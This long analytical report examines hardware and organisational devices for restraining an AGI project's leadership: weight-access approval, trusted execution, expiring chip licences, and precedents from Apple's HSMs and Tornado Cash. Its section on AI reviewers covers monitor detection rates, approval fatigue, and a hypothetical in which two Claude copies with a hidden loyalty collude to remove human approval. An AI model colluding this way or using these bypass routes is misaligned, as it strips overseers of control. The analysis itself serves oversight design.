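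Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking even this narrower commitment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres, so their staff can physically reach machines that hold the weights. Under the policy, Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if an executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, it could probably do so without much difficulty. However, he estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider this worth the risk in the following year.

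Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the objection. A second commenter from Anthropic, Holden, also said the scenario was out of scope. But he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights, a definition that would not cover most data-centre staff, and he didn't know why the policy was worded differently. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against those staff anyway.

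These replies offer two defences: that people at the cloud providers count as insiders, or that they couldn't get the weights out. The first stretches the ordinary meaning of "insider", as Habryka said. The second may be true. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its own staff can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in that claim. But Habryka was concerned about people who can take the hardware apart, and NVIDIA's protected processors, for example, aren't meant to withstand that. Anthropic hasn't published enough about its arrangements with cloud providers for an outsider to settle the question.

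Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't resolve the ambiguity. It still excludes sophisticated insiders, defines them in almost the same words, and concedes that defending against them would take more security investment than the company has made so far.

### Who can change the approval system

An approval system consists of software, a list of approvers, and the accounts of the administrators who maintain both. An administrator might add an accomplice to the list, exempt one account from the rule, or use a bypass meant for emergencies. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring extra reviews for some changes to its security code, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team for each critical part. A lone administrator would therefore have trouble changing the rule unnoticed.

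In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do. The public version of the February 2026 report redacts part of its entry on two-party approval. The redaction is sensible if it keeps useful details from thieves, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge who could switch the control off.

Protecting the weights from the chief executive is a different problem from protecting them from theft. If he wants a copy on computers that only he controls, he needs one employee to request it and another to approve it, and he can choose whom to ask. The February report specifies that the approver is a second employee, so nobody outside the company has to agree. If his staff refuse, he can order the administrators to change the rule, and he can replace those who won't. Any of these employees might resign or alert the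 board, so the rule would make his plan slower and easier to notice, but it wouldn't give the board a key that he lacks.

The approval rule covers access to the weights, but the project head who wants to plan an election may not need a copy of them, since he only has to use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a smaller incident in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's model-access service. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, though Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took any weights, so a control on the weights could have worked perfectly without preventing this misuse.

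Anthropic can also rewrite the policy behind these controls. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The same two officials usually decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead, but the board and the Trust must also approve when the case relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of its competitors.

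This version, which took effect in February, replaced lists of required controls for future models with a more flexible requirement for strong arguments that the risks are acceptable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. In April, Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This weakens the objection somewhat, but a reviewer who disagrees can't block a model.

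For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, the policy recommends controls or monitoring strong enough to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on its use. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument against delaying a model unilaterally, but it is less persuasive against restraints on a chief executive, which needn't slow research much.

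Anthropic's own plans rely more on detection. Its safety roadmap (Anthropic 2026), updated in October, sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also mentions a recent commitment to embed independent evaluators in the company. These evaluators might notice if someone weakened the approval system, and could warn others. The central records would be much less useful as a check on the leadership if only the leadership could read them.

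### Keeping the weights unreadable in use

A second approval doesn't protect the weights once they are unlocked and in use. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) help with that, and they can also restrict which programs may use the weights. A typical arrangement works as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. A processor starts a protected environment and computes a fingerprint of the program inside it.
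3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If they match, it releases the key to that environment.
5. The program decrypts the weights, and the chip keeps the rest of the machine from reading them.

If an engineer alters the program so that it copies out the weights, its fingerprint changes and the key server withholds the key. Control over the weights then depends on who can edit the list of approved programs. If the chief executive's staff can edit it, he can have them add a program that exports the weights, which he couldn't do if changes needed signatures from several independent key holders. TEEs could therefore form part of a commitment device, but only if someone outside the leadership controls the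 list.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 experts, ranked this kind of protection fourth in importance among measures to secure AI. It reports that OpenAI has called for extending the protection to AI chips and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring it into everyday use, as are Amazon and Anthropic. These efforts aim to keep data and weights secret, and don't determine who at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has to approve access.

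Most of this work covers running models, not training them. In February 2026, Anthropic considered studying whether TEEs could cover all of model development. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists this among several candidate projects, along with a trial in which even its researchers would send requests to models without handling raw weights. The company instead chose a small-scale test of isolated networks and a method for checking which model produced an output. By October it had built prototypes of both.

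Gekker and colleagues also propose a stronger device, the secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the computing on them inside a sealed unit, with no operating system and no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy them. The weights would be kept in write-once memory, separate from the memory for inputs and outputs. Users would send a question and get back an answer, much as a hardware security module (HSM) signs a message without revealing its key.

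No such module exists. An ordinary HSM contains a fairly simple processor, but this module would need something close to a full AI chip. According to Gekker and colleagues, leading firms estimate that resistance to physical attack by a powerful state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Another weakness is that someone who collects enough of the model's answers can train an imitation of it. Limiting how much each answer reveals about the model is an unsolved research problem.

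A finished module would prevent a project's leaders from retraining the copy of the model inside it to remove its refusals, because they couldn't rewrite its weights. But someone has to train the model elsewhere before loading it into the module, so a leader could keep an unlocked copy. The module would also answer a leader's questions about winning an election as readily as anyone else's, unless the model refused.

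Gekker and colleagues leave open who would hold the keys that encrypt the weights and prove that a module is genuine. The hardware manufacturer usually holds these keys for TEEs, but Gekker and colleagues suggest that modules may need a different arrangement. If the AI company held the keys, the module would protect the company from thieves but not from its chief executive. If the manufacturer held them, the executive would need its help to bypass the module, but everyone would have to trust the manufacturer. A group of outside key holders would restrain both, though an urgent security fix might have to wait for their signatures. The key holders would also need technical advice from someone other than the company to know what they were signing.

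### An AI as the second approver

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and AI was generating about half of Google's new code by early 2026, according to Gekker and colleagues. People can't read all this code closely, so companies have a reason to let another AI approve it.

Anthropic has partly automated its code review. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reported that an automated reviewer checks changes for bugs and security flaws before they go in, while humans remain responsible for approvals. The February risk report describes people reviewing shared code and a Claude model checking whether each change does what its author claims. The second approver for access to weights is still a person.

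Human approval can be weaker than it looks. Claude usually has to ask for approval before running a command that the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic found that this check appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Almost every request is harmless, so people stop paying attention. Most users also let Claude make code changes and run simple commands without asking each time.

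AI reviewers have done well in early tests. One that Anthropic uses to monitor Claude's actions caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks, and between 98% and 100% in three smaller tests. But older models generated some of the simulated attacks, and a newer model might hide its actions better. In daily use, the reviewer flags around 10,000 cases a week. Other models filter and summarise these, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

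The benefit of AI review depends on whether the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's. If a hurried human misses 30% of malicious changes (an invented figure), the AI misses 9%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 2.7% get past both. If Claude wrote the change and another copy of Claude with the same hidden loyalty reviewed it, the AI review would add nothing, so 30% would get through with the human reviewer and all of them would without one. A model from another company would probably be more independent, though it might have learned from similar data.

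An AI reviewer can be trained, as Claude is, to refuse to help with a power grab, and it can't be fired for refusing. But whoever runs the reviewer can rewrite its instructions or replace it with a more compliant model. Anthropic's prototype for checking outputs tests whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which might let an outsider detect a replacement. The outsider would also need to see the reviewer's instructions, since the same model can behave very differently when told to approve everything.

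For access to weights and changes to the approval system's own code, an AI would be more useful as an additional check that can delay a request than as one of the two approvers. If Claude wrote a change to that code and another copy of Claude approved it, they could remove the requirement for a second employee's approval without any person agreeing.

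## AI chips that stop without fresh signatures

Whoever administers a company's approval software can change it. A chip licence avoids this weakness by moving the check into the hardware. The chip stops after a limited amount of computing unless it receives a fresh signature from people outside the project's leadership. A leader who dismissed those people still couldn't produce their signatures.

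A chip's owner could block an order to switch it off, as with the nine governments' kill switches. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

### The licence loop

The most detailed circuit design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It works as follows:

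1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero and it can't do useful work.
2. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorities sign that number with their private key. The result is the licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into the chip. It also checks that the licence matches the number it has just issued, so the owner can't reuse an old one.
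5. If both checks succeed, the circuit adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit blocks part of the chip and the computing stops.

The allowance measures work, not time. If the authorities license a week of computing at full speed and the owner runs the chip at half speed, he ends the week with three and a half days of full-speed computing left. Petrie warns in an earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), that owners could also stockpile licences in case the authorities stop issuing them. A cap on how much allowance a chip can hold would limit both practices.

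Switching the chip off resets its allowance to zero. Authorities who can get the power cut can therefore keep the chip from working again until they sign. But an ordinary power failure would also stop a whole cluster until they could sign again.

### Ten thousand locks or one

Petrie would put up to 10,000 copies of this circuit on each chip. Each copy needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip. Each copy would control some small but necessary function, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to disable most of the copies without damaging the functions they control. If each took an hour (an invented figure), disabling just over half of them on one chip would take about seven months of continuous work.

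That calculation assumes the attacker has to defeat the copies one at a time. A design mistake would affect all 10,000, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. If each copy needed ten times as many transistors, the full set would use 5% of an H100, and a designer might settle for fewer copies.

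Petrie and colleagues propose a different arrangement, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a single guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world and seals both in one enclosure. If someone opens the enclosure, a tamper-response system erases the secret keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. The designers keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. One processor is easier to shield than thousands of scattered circuits, but as Ansari notes, it is a single point of failure.

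The guarantee processor can enforce more detailed rules than an off-switch because all data passes through it. It might let a chip run existing models freely but require a licence for any training run above a certain size. It could also encrypt a model so that only certain other FlexHEG devices can decrypt it.

FlexHEG would also let owners commit their chips to a set of rules that even they couldn't revoke for a fixed period. The chips could provide proof of this to others, which would meet Schelling's condition that the other side must be able to see the commitment. An AGI project could bind its cluster to its charter for a year at a time and promise to renew a few months before each expiry. If it didn't renew, its partners would have those months to respond.

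RAND's version, called offline licensing, slows an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes the chip falling to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a four-month training run would take more than 33 years. But a project head who wants to plan an election could use a model that is already trained. If one copy of the model needs eight chips, a cluster of 100,000 could still run 12,500 slowed copies, which together would do as much work as 125 copies at full speed.

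Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a simpler rule in his blog post *d/acc* (5 January 2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it gets signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work on every device, so the three bodies would have to license all devices or none.

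Buterin wanted to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He would turn to this only if he became convinced that legal liability for harm was too weak. He insisted that each signature authorise all devices or none because governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and a shared signature makes such exemptions impractical. He didn't explain how a device would recognise a new signature. A shared signature can't be tied to a different random number from each chip, so it would need another sign that it was new, such as a serial number that rises every week.

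### A council that signs every week

Suppose an AGI project fills its data centre with 100,000 licensed chips and gives the signing keys to an oversight council of three, all of whom must sign every week. Each member misses a given week with probability 0.1%, or about once in 19 years. The cluster needs 156 signatures a year, so the chance of at least one stoppage in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14.5%.

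The project could reduce the risk of an accidental shutdown by making each licence last two weeks while the council still signs a new one every week. The cluster would then stop only if the council missed two weeks in a row. Alternatively, the project could accept any two signatures out of three.

| Arrangement | Chance of a stoppage in a year | Computing time after the last approval |
|---|---|---|
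| All three sign, one-week licences | 14.5% | One week |
| All three sign, two-week licences | 0.05% | Two weeks |
| Any two sign, one-week licences | 0.02% | One week |

The two lower figures are too optimistic because they assume that misses are independent. A member who is in hospital one week will often still be there the next, and a fault in one member's signing device may also affect the other members' devices.

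Longer licences also change who has the advantage in a dispute. When a licence is about to expire, the advantage lies with whoever is content for the cluster to stop. A council member who wants a concession can hold out until the last hour, when the project is about to lose its income and customers. An extra week puts the head of the project under less pressure to give in, but he can also use it to copy the weights elsewhere, try to sway the council members or finish whatever they objected to.

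How much he could finish depends on the task. Two weeks is only about a ninth of a four-month training run, so a council that refuses to renew the licences can stop the run well before the end. But a model could write a plan for winning an election in an afternoon. Licences therefore control training much better than use, unless the council learns of a forbidden use before it starts.

The all-or-none rule would also be awkward within a single project. If one signature covers the whole cluster, the council can't stop the head's training run without also cutting off the chemist and every paying customer, so its members will hesitate to use their power. With FlexHEG, chips whose licence had expired could instead fall back on what Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset, which always permits certain work, such as running an approved model with its safeguards in place. The council could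 then refuse a training run without interrupting the existing service. This lowers the break-even rule's E, the harm done by a mistaken refusal.

Because the baseline is meant to protect owners from whoever issues the licences, nobody can easily force an owner to update it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that its bugs and loopholes "could not reliably be fixed later". The chips would also keep running the approved model if it turned out to be dangerous.

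The number of signatures is a more mundane problem. If each of 100,000 chips had 10,000 circuits, and each circuit produced its own random number, the council would have to issue a billion licences a week. Its members would have to approve each week's batch once and let hardware security modules (HSMs) do the signing. They might be tempted to leave the modules signing automatically, without their approval, particularly after a power failure in the middle of the night. The licences would then do little to restrain the project's leaders, much as a launch code of eight zeros did little to restrain a missile crew.

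### When the chips could be ready

As of April 2026, Ansari had found no working prototype of a chip off-switch or of multi-party control of training runs, and he rated the second idea "speculative". Signing is the easier part because threshold signatures already exist, but the hardware that depends on them was still missing.

He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip companies to develop such mechanisms, and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar figure by a different method. They estimate one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones useless for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would finish between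 mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

Retrofitting existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could design and test one form of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to those chips. One option is to replace a server's network card with a guarantee processor. The leader's technicians could remove the processor, so it would also need a secure enclosure.

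Changing the chip's firmware, the low-level code that controls it, would be faster still. Many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a manufacturer could issue a version that requires licences. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on this protection, in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, so that it accepts altered firmware. Most employees couldn't do this, but a project's head has hardware engineers and free access to the building.

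A single project could order licensed chips for its own cluster as soon as someone made them, without waiting for them to spread around the world. The years this spread would take still matter because, until the old chips are obsolete, a leader who loses his cluster can look for another.

### Pressure on the signers

Requiring all three council members to sign protects well against a leader who tries to force their approval. If each member has a 10% chance of giving in to threats, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three give in is only 0.1%. But anyone who wants to stop the project needs only one member to withhold a signature, and the chance that at least one gives in is 27%. Threats against the council might therefore work better for a rival company or a foreign government trying to stop the project than for the project's own head.

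Licences resist coercion better than a split decryption key does. Someone who forces the key holders to unlock a model once can keep a readable copy for good, but they would have to force a council to sign every week. That gives the council members time to escape or raise the alarm, and the chips stop soon after they do. This advantage disappears if the leader obtains the signing keys, so the members should keep the keys in hardware security modules (HSMs) that never reveal them.

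FlexHEG has another vulnerability, because an update can change the rules for approving later updates. A leader who controlled enough signers for a single day could have them approve an update that made him the only signer from then on. Building the public key into the circuit would prevent this, but a council whose rules were also in the circuit would have to buy new chips to correct them, even just to move from requiring three signatures to requiring two out of three. As a compromise, the project could require more signatures and a waiting period for any update that changes who signs.

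In an international project, governments would object that remote disablement gives the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computers. Ansari describes this political objection as the main one. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide scheme would have significant potential for abuse. They would require several major states to approve every rule, so that no state could use the chips for its own purposes, and would publish the whole design so that rivals could inspect it. In principle, this answers much of the objection, but Ansari reports that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

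### Opening the chip

No chip is likely to withstand a government laboratory indefinitely, but Ansari argues that it doesn't have to. He proposes the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material, which is that tampering should leave evidence inspectors can find. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors would have a good chance of catching the tampering by checking a random sample. If someone has altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

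The inspector would be less likely to catch a back door added to the design itself. Every chip would match the blueprint, so only an audit of the blueprint could reveal it. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain interference the more serious threat from states.

Evidence of tampering deters people who want to tamper in secret. A leader who is openly taking over a project has less reason to care about leaving evidence, particularly if he controls who may enter the building. Petrie and Aarne likewise think that evidence is enough for checking what chips have done in the past, but that a binding promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can bypass the rules.

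An enclosure like this will sometimes destroy a chip by mistake. This is less serious than a device erasing the model weights by mistake, because each enclosure is triggered separately. If 0.1% of the enclosures misfired each year (another invented figure), a project with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 of them annually. The danger is that a shared cause, such as a cooling failure, sets off every sensor in the hall.

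### Chips outside the scheme

A leader whose cluster has stopped could rent ordinary chips or buy old ones, and he may not need them all in one place. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, and it was unclear whether such methods could keep up with them, but distributed training makes it harder to find an illicit training run by looking for a single large data centre.

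FlexHEG's encryption helps with part of this problem. If the project's model can run only on its own licensed chips, a leader can't run it on a warehouse of ordinary ones. He would have to train a replacement, which would take far more computing. A country that makes its own chips could still gradually leave the scheme by producing unlicensed ones.

Buterin regards his own proposal as a stopgap for similar reasons. He expects anything possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. A council's refusal would therefore gain time, and its value depends on how the council and its allies use that time.

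### When the signature method fails

Internet operators can replace the DNS root key, but Petrie deliberately made the public key part of the chip's circuit so that nobody, including the owner, could change it after manufacture. A thief who obtains the matching private key can therefore issue licences for as long as the chips last, and if the signers lose every copy of it, the chips stop permanently. Replacing council members is easier, because the old members can divide the same private key among the new ones.

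The signature method may also turn out to be weak, and someone could then forge licences without stealing the signing key. The signature method Rainbow failed this way in 2022.

Rainbow was one of three finalists when NIST was choosing standards for signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Ward Beullens then showed, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), how to work out the private key from the public one, which would let an attacker sign anything. At Rainbow's lowest security level, finding the key took an ordinary laptop 53 hours on average.

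Rainbow had been public since 2005, so the attack shows that expert review can miss a serious flaw for a long time. NIST didn't select Rainbow, and the attack isn't evidence that other quantum-resistant methods are weak. Petrie's advice to choose well-validated methods is sound, but a manufacturer that had built Rainbow into its chips in 2021 couldn't have removed it.

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, an older, widely used signature method that cryptographers expect a large enough quantum computer to break. A manufacturer that wants only one method therefore has to accept either this weakness or newer mathematics that experts have had less time to test.

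A secret flaw would be a particular problem for a device meant to restrain an AGI project. Petrie warns that states may know of unpublished weaknesses, and a project with a very capable model could use it to look for them. The head of the project might then learn, months before the council, that the council's signatures could be forged, and could keep this secret.

Petrie's main protection is to put several signature methods on the same chip. Every circuit has to receive a valid licence before the chip works, so someone who can forge one kind is still blocked by the rest. Some circuits could use secret random bits instead of cryptography. Each would store 10,000 bits, with a copy held by the authorities, and each licence would have to supply 50 of them. No mathematical discovery would help an attacker guess random bits. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an attacker might have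 seen half of the stored bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to get the other 25 in a licence right, which would take about a year at one guess per second. These circuits require a licence only once a month, so a council that had to rely on them would take longer to stop the cluster.

Mixing methods makes forgery harder but increases the danger from losing keys. The council would have to keep the keys for every method, and losing all copies of any one key would disable the chips, just as one missing key made it impossible to count the votes in the cryptographers' election.

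FlexHEG's guarantee processor could receive a new signature method as a firmware update. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update every three months or so and blocking any chip that hasn't installed it, so a leader couldn't put off a repair for long. But the chip also has to check the update's signature. If that signature uses the flawed method, the leader could forge an update that removes the council, unless the council sends out a repair first.

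## Destroying the power to change a system: Apple and Tornado Cash

Petrie's chip with an unchangeable public key is still only a design, but Apple has for years run servers that it says it can't reprogram. The servers protect customers' stored passwords, and Apple destroyed the smart cards needed to change their rules. In 2020, the developers of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, gave up the power to alter its central code. No public evidence shows that anyone has regained control of either system. Governments have instead put pressure on the people and services around them. Apple withdrew a related privacy feature in Britain after a secret order, and prosecutors in two countries charged Tornado Cash's developers.

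### Ten guesses

iCloud Keychain copies a customer's passwords between their devices through Apple's servers. Someone who loses all their devices needs a way to get the passwords back, and few people can remember a long encryption key. Apple lets them use a short code instead, usually the phone's passcode. As with the codes on nuclear weapons, such a short code is safe only if something limits the guesses.

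Apple gives that job to hardware security modules (HSMs). Krstić (2016), in *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security*, a talk he gave as Apple's head of security engineering, explained the procedure:

1. The phone encrypts the passwords with a strong random key. It then encrypts that key so that only a particular group of five HSMs can decrypt it.
2. A customer who wants the passwords back proves to the HSMs that they know the code, using a method that never sends the code itself to Apple.
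3. Each HSM keeps its own count of failed attempts, and at least three of the five must agree that the customer has attempts left.
4. If the code is right, the customer's new device receives the key. After the tenth failure, nobody can recover it.

Apple uses five HSMs so that customers don't lose their passwords when one breaks. If each counted guesses separately, a thief inside the data centre could cut the connections between them and try ten codes on each. The majority vote prevents this, because any two groups of three HSMs share at least one HSM, and its count includes the earlier guesses.

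*Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, a page in Apple's security guide, gives the same limit. After several wrong codes, a customer must call Apple support for more attempts, but the tenth failure still destroys the escrow record.

### The cards and the blender

The HSMs' firmware sets the limit, so anyone who could change the firmware could remove the limit. To load new firmware, Apple's staff had to sign it using several administrative smart cards together. They made these cards when they set up each fleet of HSMs, then sealed the cards in tamper-proof bags. Three organisations within Apple kept the bags in separate safes.

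Before a fleet went into service, members of all three organisations met in a secure facility and compared the serial numbers on the bags and cards. They certified that the bags had stayed sealed and that no other cards existed. Then they put the cards through a blender. According to Apple's guide, the HSMs now delete their private key if anyone tries to change their firmware. Affected customers get a message and can store their passwords again.

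If all this happened as Krstić described, it binds Apple's chief executive as firmly as its engineers. Outsiders have to take most of it on trust. A researcher can find the certificate that identifies Apple's HSMs in an iPhone's software, but the certificate doesn't show how many cards Apple made. IANA streams its ceremonies and brings in outside officers, whereas the card carriers Krstić described all worked for Apple. Their three organisations also answer to the same chief executive, who could in principle have told them all to keep a spare card.

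Someone could also have used the genuine cards to sign a second, malicious version of the firmware and loaded it after the cards were gone. Apple's staff therefore certified that they had signed no other code that the HSMs would accept. They also certified that no other way of changing the code "is known", which does not rule out an undiscovered flaw.

The lock covers only the HSMs already in service. As MacSurfer reported from the talk, Apple can set up a new fleet and send out a software update. It would have to do this to repair a serious fault, but it could also do it to weaken the protection. Schneier (2016), in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault*, argued similarly that Apple would have to replace the HSMs to let the police in, in reply to people who thought Apple had shown how to build a safe back door. An update could also record the passcode as the customer types it, which would bypass the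 HSMs. So destroying the cards protects the passwords of someone who has lost their phone better than those of someone who keeps installing Apple's updates.

### Britain's order to Apple

By February 2025, the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, explain that such a notice obliges a company to stay able to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing encryption it has applied. The notice doesn't itself authorise surveillance.

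The dispute is about Advanced Data Protection (ADP), a separate feature from the password system. Apple normally holds the keys to customers' device backups, photos and notes, so it can decrypt them when it receives a warrant. Customers who turn on ADP keep those keys on their own devices, and Apple can no longer read the data. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain. It listed ten kinds of data that ADP would no longer be available to protect, and said that iCloud Keychain would keep its existing protection.

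The order therefore left the HSMs and their ten-guess limit unchanged. Apple had promised that it couldn't read certain data, but not that it would keep offering the service in every country.

The missing keys still made a difference to people who already used ADP. Apple can't turn ADP off for them, so it has told them they will have to turn it off themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple had still not set a deadline by late November 2026.

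The legal dispute has outlasted one version of the order. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, apparently covering only British users. A tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

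On 19 November 2026, the tribunal rejected the government's argument that confirming the notice would harm national security. Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges explicitly confirmed Apple had received a notice. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. According to their judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

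A company that receives such a notice may not reveal it without the government's permission. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and the attorney general, but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. If Apple had held the keys to ADP data, it could have obeyed without anyone noticing. Because Apple didn't hold them, it had to change the product, and anyone in Britain who tried to turn on ADP could see that the feature was unavailable.

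The head of an AGI project might likewise receive an order that he couldn't mention to his board or foreign partners. If he had already destroyed the override keys, it would be harder for him to comply in secret, though he still wouldn't be entitled to disobey.

### How Tornado Cash gave up control

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, or programs stored on Ethereum, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and receives a secret note. The user can later withdraw the same sum to a new address by proving that they have a valid note, without revealing which deposit it came from. The more people use a pool, the harder it is to connect a withdrawal to a deposit.

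When Tornado Cash began in 2019, its developers could change the pool contracts, which gave them control over users' money. They gave this up in May 2020. NewsBTC reported that they set the operator address, the account with power over each contract, to a string of zeros. Nobody has a private key for that address, and the old key no longer gives any control over the contracts, even if a developer kept a copy.

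The proofs that users submit depend on public numbers that someone has to calculate from a secret. Anyone who knew the secret could also steal the money, by forging a proof and emptying the pools. In *SoK*, a survey of these set-ups, Wang, Cohney and Bonneau call the secret a "dangerous trapdoor". The developers dealt with this risk by having strangers build up the secret together.

A simplified example starts with a public number g. The first person picks 4, publishes g⁴ and deletes the 4. The second picks 7, raises the published number to the seventh power to get g²⁸, and deletes the 7. The third picks 5, publishes g¹⁴⁰ and deletes the 5. The trapdoor is 140, but someone who knows the 4 and the 5 can't calculate it without the 7. With realistically large numbers, they can't work it out from the published result either, as with the partial results in threshold decryption. One honest deletion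 is therefore enough to destroy the whole secret. The cryptographers' election failed because it needed all three keys and one went missing, but here everyone wants a piece to be missing.

L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash*, a technical review by a group that monitors Ethereum projects, counts 1,114 contributions to this ceremony. Suppose, very pessimistically, that each contributor had a 99% chance of keeping their piece and joining a plot. If they decided independently, the chance that all of them did so would be 0.99¹¹¹⁴, or about 1 in 73,000. But 664 of the contributions were anonymous, and one person could have made many of them. The same calculation for only the 450 identified contributors gives about 1.1%. A flaw in software that they all used could also have leaked every piece at once.

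Outsiders can check far more about Tornado Cash than about Apple's ceremony. The contracts are public, and the developers published the list of participants and an archive of their contributions. Outside programmers read the code for *How does Tornado Cash actually work?*, published by the American cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, and found that nobody could change the core contracts.

Someone still has to do the checking, which can take years. Until July 2026, L2BEAT listed one component of the newer pools as unverified and warned that a back door in it would compromise every pool that used it. L2BEAT's researchers then compared the component with the published design by hand and confirmed that it matched.

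Holders of Tornado Cash's TORN tokens can still vote to change its official website and the software that routes deposits to the pools. L2BEAT warns that a malicious change to either could cost users their deposits. It also reports that malicious versions of the website have passed such votes, and that an attacker exploited the website in 2024. A project that locked its model weights but let its leaders change the software around them would have a similar weakness.

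### Sanctions and prosecutions

Once the contracts had no operator, nobody could stop criminals from using them. North Korea's Lazarus Group, which had stolen almost a billion dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, used Tornado Cash to launder money. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the website and 37 contracts, at least 20 of which nobody could change. Many of the operators who assemble Ethereum's transactions into blocks then refused to include transactions involving the contracts, but the contracts kept running.

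Six users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law allows the Treasury to block foreign property, but the court's opinion, *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property because nobody could own or control them. The ruling didn't extend this reasoning to contracts that someone could still change, and Judge Willett suggested that Congress might update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. In autumn 2026, the pools held about $673 million, and the core contracts had not changed since 18 May 2020.

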